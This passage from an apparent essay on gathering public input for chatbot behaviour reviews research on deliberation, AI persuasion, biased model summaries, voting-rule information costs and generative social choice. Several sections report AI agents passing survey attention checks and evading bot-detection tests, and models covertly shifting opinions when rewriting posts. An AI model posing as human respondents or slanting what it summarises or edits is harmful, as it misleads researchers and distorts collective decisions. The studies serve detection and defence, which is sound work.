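Organizers also influence what participants hear. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested this in a class of 107 students who discussed their writing and exam requirements in groups of about five before voting on them. Some randomly chosen moderators stayed neutral, while others made a few remarks in favor of one option. Those remarks significantly influenced students' attitudes and behavior. The experiment covered only one class, but the students were making a real decision and the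 moderators intervened only lightly. Spada and Vreeland warn that interest groups could take over a deliberation this way.

A chatbot can replace the moderator or the experts who answer questions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. For one model, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which worked 27% better than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point.

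Methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This matters for briefings because participants would naturally take a large number of factual claims as a sign that the source is reliable.

These participants had been paid to discuss a topic that someone else chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers tried to prompt conversations about economics, but 40% of this group never encountered the subject. Support for a basic income of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In another group, a single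 openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. The larger figure is more relevant to a deliberation, though, because the organizer chooses the subject and participants have agreed to discuss it. In a vote of 55 to 45, a 21-point effect on only the 55 in the majority would change about 12 votes and reverse the result. Opposing speakers would probably reduce the effect, and people may hold firmer views on other subjects. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior too, so the changes aren't confined to survey answers.

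### Who writes the summary

A developer can add up a million ratings but can't read a million comments, so a model has to summarize them. Whoever chooses the model and its instructions can affect which views the summary includes, and the summary can be biased even if nobody intends it.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions and had 18 models summarize them. It used 4,500 other people's ratings of sample summaries to train a model that scores summaries from 0 to 1. The study then collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked the people who wrote them whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst models differed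 by 0.07 in their overall scores.

The small size of minorities doesn't explain the gap alone, because randomly chosen groups of similar size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002. However, the scores are rough and correlate with people's own ratings at only about 0.48.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found other biases when five models summarized European Parliament debates. The summaries tended to omit people who spoke in the middle of a debate, represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and represented left-of-center parties better. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help. Summarizing each speech separately before combining them greatly reduced the bias against people who spoke in the middle, but the differences between parties and languages remained. The study of 3,000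 opinions found that the order of comments had no meaningful effect, perhaps because survey comments are much shorter than speeches.

Participants may also let a model rewrite their contributions. In a pilot survey described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open-ended question. Some may not have been using AI, but those who were may have submitted an opinion slightly different from their own. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example toward gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly did so in the same direction, so using several models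 wouldn't cancel the bias.

Small shifts can grow when people respond to one another's edited messages. Suppose opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and everyone starts at 0.5. A model moves each message a tenth of the way toward 0.8, so the first messages read as 0.53. People then form a new opinion by giving 20% weight to their starting view and 80% to what they read, and keep doing so as the discussion continues. In the mathematical model that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, opinions settle at the value x that satisfies

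x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.8),

which is about 0.586. The group has moved by 0.086, nearly three times as far as a single edit moved the first messages.

Whoever writes a model's instructions can cause such a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. On abortion, its explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to a single guideline that X gave the model.

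### One person under many names

A rule is false-name-proof if no participant can gain by taking part under extra names. Majority voting is not false-name-proof, because if 55 people want a full answer and 45 want a refusal, one of the 45 can reverse the result with 11 extra accounts, making it 56 to 55. Letting one randomly drawn ballot decide is strategyproof, but the same 11 accounts would raise the chance of a refusal from 45% to just over 50%.

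False-name-proof rules exist. With two options, a developer could choose the one that everybody supports and toss a coin if anyone disagrees. Extra names can't remove somebody else's disagreement, so nobody gains by adding them. But this rule treats a vote of 99 to 1 like a vote of 50 to 50. Any rule that responds to how many people support each option depends on each name belonging to a different person, so the developer has to check who is taking part.

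One person can submit many ratings or written answers under fake names, but written answers used to offer some protection because inventing many different ones took work. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. A model summarizing comments could also report one person's argument as a widespread concern if it was submitted in a dozen different wordings.

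In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that a fake participant on a survey platform would have to do more than pass a check. It would also need a credible account history and have to evade systems that look for coordinated activity. One of the five authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but later evidence partly supports their objection.

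Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they had met in person. They kept the five tests that best separated the two groups, and 2.4% of the people failed at least one of these. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service using Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. Even so, including them affected the results, because they rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the other respondents did.

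The tests never detected an agent built with full knowledge of them. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and the survey paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would use it to make money. That loss is less likely to deter someone who wants to change a chatbot's behavior. Eleven such responses would cost about $69, plus whatever it took to obtain the accounts.

Faking participants is also getting cheaper. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents each complete a survey 40 times. Three ran on the researchers' own computer for little more than the price of electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents' free-text answers differed from those of 3,242 human participants far more than their ratings or timing did. Asking for reasons may therefore help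 a developer identify fake participants, even though it also lets them say more. Newer models have surpassed those tested in early 2026, so this advantage may not last.

### Whether publicity keeps speakers honest

Speaking in public may restrain people who would lie on a secret ballot. Jon Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy." Selfish speakers have to defend their proposals as good for everyone, because openly selfish arguments rarely persuade others. To avoid looking like hypocrites, they may have to accept what their stated principle implies even when it goes against their interests. Tess could still claim that the answer would help burglars, but Mia could ask her how, and whether she would also ban published books on locks.

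This requires only that people want to appear sincere, so it could work even if discussion doesn't make them care about reasons for their own sake. It works best on claims that others can check. It is weaker when speakers can find a respectable principle that fits their interests, which a language model can suggest in seconds.

Evidence from real committees is mixed. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a delay of about five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chair. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found signs that less experienced members conformed more but also prepared more thoroughly. These results suggest that a developer who publishes a discussion could lose some honest dissent along with some dishonest arguments, though neither result shows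 that publicity made anyone less selfish.

### What each defense protects

**Random invitation** protects against people who seek out a consultation to swing its result. *Attack of the bots* (Madola, DeWitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a paid health survey meant for people at a few places in North Carolina. It received 13 responses in six months, then more than 500 in one hour after somebody posted the link on social media. Opening extra accounts doesn't raise a person's chance of being invited if the developer draws names from a list of verified people, but it does if the developer draws from a list of accounts.

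**Identity checks** protect the count of participants. Zhang and colleagues found that the platforms with few suspect responses had enrollment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. But a verified person can still submit text that a model wrote. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that asking people not to do this has limited effect, although the AI agents in that study often identified themselves and declined to answer. Identity checks may also drive away people in hiding.

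In-person meetings make it hard for someone to take part twice or have a model answer for them, but a moderator or briefing can still be biased. To detect moderator bias, organizers could rotate moderators between groups at random and check whether opinions shift differently with any of them.

**Participant approval** protects against a summary that misstates what people said, provided the developer looks at more than the total. If a summary leaves out the views of 8 people in 100, the other 92 may still approve it. It is better to ask each participant whether the summary includes their own view, and to report the results separately for people on each side. Participants could abuse this by rejecting an accurate summary that hurts their cause, so someone would have to compare disputed passages with the original comments.

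Publishing transcripts lets outsiders make that comparison, look for slanted moderation, or run the comments through a different model. Outsiders still can't tell from the transcripts whether Tess believed what she said, and publication could expose someone who described being stalked. A developer could remove identifying details before publication and have an independent reviewer compare the edited text with the original.

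## What richer input costs to collect, process and check

Comparing a summary with hundreds of original comments takes far longer than recounting votes. Richer input can also take more of participants' time and more computation, and it can leave outsiders unable to check the result. But input that is harder to give isn't always harder to process. Participants may find it harder to choose a score from 0 to 100 than to write a comment, but anyone can add up the scores, while a developer with thousands of comments needs a model to interpret them.

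### How much information each format carries

One way to measure the size of an answer is in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different answers a participant could give. For ten options, the common formats compare as follows.

| Format | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison between two options | 2 | 1 |
| Naming a favorite | 10 | 3.3 |
| Approving or disapproving of each option | 1,024 | 10 |
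| A full ranking | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| A rating from 0 to 100 for each option | about 10²⁰ | 66.6 |

A written comment can carry much more information. With a vocabulary of a million words, each word could carry up to 20 bits, so a 100-word comment could carry up to 2,000 bits. Real prose carries far less because many words are predictable.

The number of bits people send is a poor measure of their effort. Choosing between two long chatbot answers gives the developer one bit but may take several minutes of reading. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the cost of sending information from the difficulty of putting numbers on one's preferences. For rankings, though, the bit count indicates some of the work. Someone who sorts ten answers by comparing two at a time may need at least 22 comparisons, because there are about 3.6 million possible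 orders and 21 yes-or-no results can distinguish only about 2.1 million.

The communication complexity of a voting rule is the number of bits that participants must send, in the worst case, to determine the winner. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, ranked 11 rules by this measure. Plurality, which needs only each participant's favorite, has the lowest complexity. The Borda count, which standard reward learning implicitly applies, has the third highest. Reward learning avoids collecting full rankings by estimating the result from a sample of comparisons.

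Some voting rules that seem to require full rankings need less information if participants answer in stages. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. Participants can start by naming only their favorite, and then name another only if that option is eliminated. With ten options, the first one eliminated is the favorite of at most a tenth of participants, the next of at most a ninth, and so on. Each person therefore provides at most 6.2 bits on average, compared with 21.8 for a full ranking, but people may have to stay available for nine rounds.

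### What the extra bits achieve

Extra information is worth collecting only if it improves the decision. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019), Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues designed ballots to reduce distortion, the worst-case loss of utility, using as few bits as possible. They assume that each person's utilities add up to 1.

With ten options, a person's favorite is then worth between 0.1 and 1 to them. If participants name only their favorites, the winning option might provide only 1% of the best possible average utility. Mandal and colleagues add one bit by also asking each participant whether their favorite is worth more than 1/√10, or about 0.32. The developer counts each vote as the highest value in its range, either 0.32 or 1, and picks the option with the highest total.

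Let T be the sum of all these counts. No option's total utility can exceed T, since nobody values an option more than their favorite. The winner receives at least T/10. Its true utility may be lower, but by a factor of at most 3.2, because the top of each range is 3.2 times the bottom. So the winner has at least 1/32 of the best possible utility, about three times the guarantee without the extra bit.

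Coarse ratings do much better. Suppose each participant sorts the ten options into four categories, with boundaries at about 1%, 5% and 22% of that participant's total utility. This takes 20 bits per participant, slightly less than a full ranking. By the same kind of argument, the winner has nearly a fifth of the best possible utility. A rule that uses full rankings without randomness can't improve on plurality's guarantee by more than a constant factor.

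However, judging whether one answer provides 5% or 22% of the value of all ten is an odd task, and participants might do it badly. Assuming that everyone's utilities add up to 1 also gives everyone the same total stake, so these ballots can't give extra weight to the ten people in hiding.

Amanatidis and colleagues start from full rankings and add a few questions about strength. If the developer also learns what each person's top q options are worth to them, on a scale that means the same for everyone, the distortion is at most

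1 + (m − 1)/q

for m options. With ten options, asking about the favorite alone gives 10, and asking about the top three gives 4.

Better-chosen questions can achieve more when the list is long. The developer can look for the last option in someone's ranking that is worth at least half as much as their favorite. A search that starts in the middle and halves the list each time takes at most four questions for ten options. The developer then treats everything above that point as worth about the same, and repeats the search with other fractions. The number of questions needed to keep distortion below a fixed limit grows as (log m)², where m is the number of options. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 99 questions for 1,000 options and 11 for ten. With ten options, it would be simpler to ask for all ten values. Distortion still stays below a fixed limit if the answers are off by a constant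 factor, such as two.

One question per person can be enough under simple conditions that opinions about chatbots seldom meet. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) presents a method that gets close to the best average distortion by asking each person one question about preference strength, provided that people's values are random and each is either 0 or 1.

In *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, Mandal, Shah and Woodruff later found how many bits any such ballot needs. Apart from logarithmic factors, reaching distortion d takes m/d bits per person if the question is fixed in advance, and m/d³ if the developer picks one question at random and asks everyone that question. With a fixed question, halving the distortion therefore takes about twice as many bits.

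These bounds apply when everyone gets the same question. The researchers defend this as normal practice in elections, but note that much shorter answers are enough when different people get different questions. Developers already show raters different pairs of answers. They could likewise divide participants at random into ten groups and have each group rate a different option. Each person would then send 6.7 bits instead of 67. The developer would need about ten times as many people for the same precision, and would not learn how any one person rates the options relative to each other.

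Choosing the winner partly at random can also reduce how much information voters need to send. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) treats people and options as points in a space, where a person's loss is their distance from the winner. It proves that if voters simultaneously send b bits each and the rule uses no chance, distortion with m options is at least (2m − 4)/b − 1. With 1,000 options and ten bits per voter, enough to name a favorite, the minimum is about 199. Picking the favorite on a randomly drawn ballot has low distortion with the same ten bits, but then one person decides the outcome.

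Without randomness, a developer can't save much by letting most participants stay silent either. Suppose two options lie at −1 and 1 on a line. A share s of participants answer, and they all sit near 0 but slightly prefer the option at −1, so it wins. The silent participants might all be at 1. The average loss is then about s + 2(1 − s) under the winner and s under the other option, a ratio of (2 − s)/s. Keeping this ratio to at most 3 requires answers from at least half of the participants. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves that this limit holds no matter how many rounds of questions the developer asks.

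### Participants' time

The only data on how much longer it takes to name a price than to make a plain comparison comes from Whitfill and Slocum's five raters, who reported spending roughly 6% to 10% more time per item. They estimated this from memory, but it is plausible because most of the work is reading the two answers. At that rate, collecting 25,000 prices takes about as long as collecting 27,000 comparisons.

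Writing takes longer. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) had 100 Americans answer open questions about abortion policy, rate five statements and explain their ratings. Participants wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each and took a median of 26 minutes.

Discussion takes the most time, and it also reduces participation. In the American part of the 2023 forum on chatbots, 41% of the people invited took part and completed the final survey, compared with 61% of the control group, which only had to answer surveys. The weekend of discussion therefore seems to have reduced completion by about a third.

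If a developer paid participants $15 an hour, the abortion survey would cost about $6.50 per person. A weekend with ten hours of discussion would cost $150 per person, or about $59,000 for the forum's 393 American participants, not counting experts, briefing materials and staff. The same $59,000 would pay about 9,000 people to take the written survey.

### Models that interpret and predict people's views

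Free text also has to become something that a rule can combine. Conitzer and colleagues propose doing this with two models:

1. An interpretation model receives a prompt, the possible answers, a participant's comment and some facts about that participant. It converts the comment into ratings. For "just answer, and don't lecture me", it might give the full answer 9, the cautious answer 3 and the refusal 1.
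2. A preference model learns to predict these ratings from the same information without the comment. It can then estimate ratings for prompts that nobody has commented on.
3. The developer draws up a list of personal profiles that matches the population, and the preference model rates each answer for each profile.
4. An explicit rule, such as the sum, combines the ratings into a reward for training.

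If the developer leaves out the personal facts, the preference model is an ordinary reward model, and training again obscures how disagreements are settled. Including these facts lets the developer correct an unrepresentative sample or try another rule for combining preferences without asking anyone again. The developer could also skip the training and simulate a vote whenever a user sends a prompt. With 20 candidate answers and 500 profiles, that would take 10,000 predictions per prompt.

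The preference model learns from the interpretation model's ratings, so it copies any misreadings. It may also miss differences that the profiles don't show, and then its predictions can be right on average but still give the wrong result under some rules. In the address case, 90 people gain 1 unit each and 10 people in hiding lose 20 each. If nothing in the profiles shows who is in hiding, a model that predicts averages will predict a loss of 1.1 for everyone. The sum is still correct, at −110. But the worst-off rule would use a loss of 1.1 instead of 20, and a simulated majority vote would reject the feature 100 to 0, although the real vote was 90 to 10 in favor.

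### Generative social choice

In an approach called generative social choice, Fish and colleagues use models to write the options as well as to predict what people think of them. They first prove what a method would achieve if the models were perfect, then test how accurate the models are. In their main application, the method takes participants' opinions and produces a short list of statements that represents those opinions proportionally.

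Suppose the method must produce five statements for 100 participants. A model first writes the statement that 20 people can agree on most strongly, meaning the one whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The method assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, then repeats the process with the other 80.

With perfect models, this guarantees that the method never neglects a group of 20 or more. A group is neglected if its members would all rate some possible statement at, say, 5 or higher, but all received statements they rate below 5. Suppose such a group existed. The whole group was still available when its first member was about to receive a statement, so the model could have written one that 20 people rate at 5 or higher. The statement it chose must do at least as well, so that member rates it at 5 or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

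GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted participants' ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 with an average error of 0.93. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was poor at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used a separate clustering method.

They then showed the five statements on abortion to 100 new participants and assigned 20 people to each statement so that the overall ratings were as high as possible. 84 participants said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Asking GPT-4o directly for five representative statements did nearly as well, at 78. The more elaborate method offers a guarantee, but how useful it is depends on how accurate the predictions are. Many people have settled views on abortion, which probably makes their ratings easier to predict than their choices between two similar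 chatbot answers.

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, shows how errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose predicted ratings are never off by more than 1 point, and every statement a model writes has at least 80% of the support the best possible statement would have. The method can then neglect a group of 20, but not a group of 25 whose members would all gain more than 2 points from another statement. The researchers proved that no method can lower the 2-point threshold without more accurate predictions. The average error of 0.93 in the abortion survey isn't enough to meet the 1-point condition, because individual errors can be much larger than the average.

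They also built a system that needs only unstructured text and a word limit. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It outscored four simpler methods on all four sets, but GPT-4o, not the reviewers or residents, scored the statements. The scoring version of GPT-4o was prompted differently from the one inside the system, and the two versions' predictions about the same people correlated only weakly, so at least one must often have been wrong.

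The system took 31 to 65 minutes per set and processed at least 9.6 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read. That is over 100,000 tokens per participant, whereas a spreadsheet can add up 80 people's ratings instantly. Newer models are faster and probably predict better, so the computing required matters less than the errors.

Those errors would be easier to tolerate if the stakes were lower. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a method that builds a statement piece by piece. It uses a model of each participant to keep the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. One suggested use is to give the statement back to participants for further discussion, where they could reject a bad one.

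### Checking that an input counted

With a simple vote, participants can check the count themselves. The developer gives each of the 100 participants a private code and publishes every vote next to its code. Participants can then find their own votes, and anyone can confirm that F has 55 and R has 45. Outsiders would still need assurance that each code belongs to a real person.

The same procedure works for rankings and ratings, but detailed ballots are harder to keep anonymous. With about 10²⁰ possible sets of ratings, nearly every participant's set will be unique. Someone who knows a few of a person's ratings could use them to find the rest, and someone who bribes or threatens a participant could demand an unusual pattern and look for it in the published ballots. The developer can publish only totals instead, but then participants can't find their own entries.

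Totals preserve everything that some voting rules need. In *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, Xia and Conitzer (2010) studied how few bits can summarize one group's votes and still determine the winner once the other votes are known. For the Borda count, one total per option is enough. If one group's totals are 110 for F, 100 for C and 90 for R, a developer can add another group's totals and get the same result as counting all the ballots together. Summaries written by a model don't have this property. Two accurate summaries of the same comments can support different decisions, and there is no agreed way to add summaries together.

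Participants could still check parts of the process proposed by Conitzer and colleagues. The developer could show people the ratings that the interpretation model drew from their comments and let them correct them. Once the ratings are final, anyone can apply the published rule to them. The preference model is harder to check because it replaces participants with profiles, so nobody can find their own entry. The developer could leave some participants out of the training data and publish how well the model predicts their ratings, but that would test its general accuracy, not whether it took account of any one person.

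Collecting simple votes doesn't make ordinary reward learning checkable either. Participants could confirm that their comparisons are in the published data, but not what effect those comparisons had. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a reward model has to generalize to new answers, new prompts and people who weren't asked. So whether the public can check a decision depends on both the format of the input and how the developer processes it.

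For high-stakes uses of generative social choice, Fish and colleagues recommend a final vote in which participants rate the model's statements alongside other participants' statements. The developer would adopt the model's list only if no participant's statement revealed a neglected group, and could otherwise choose from the rated statements. This protects participants even if the model is completely unreliable, and anyone can count the ratings. But people have to return for another round, and the vote can't reveal a group that would have preferred a statement nobody wrote.

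Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the conditions used to judge voting rules could also be used to audit AI systems. One condition is that extra support for an option should never hurt it. An auditor could change ten participants' votes in favor of the cautious answer, have the developer retrain the model, and check whether the new model gives that answer less often. This would test whether votes affect the finished system in the right direction, which recounting them can't do. Each test would require another training run, and the public would have to trust the auditor because few other people could afford to repeat the test.
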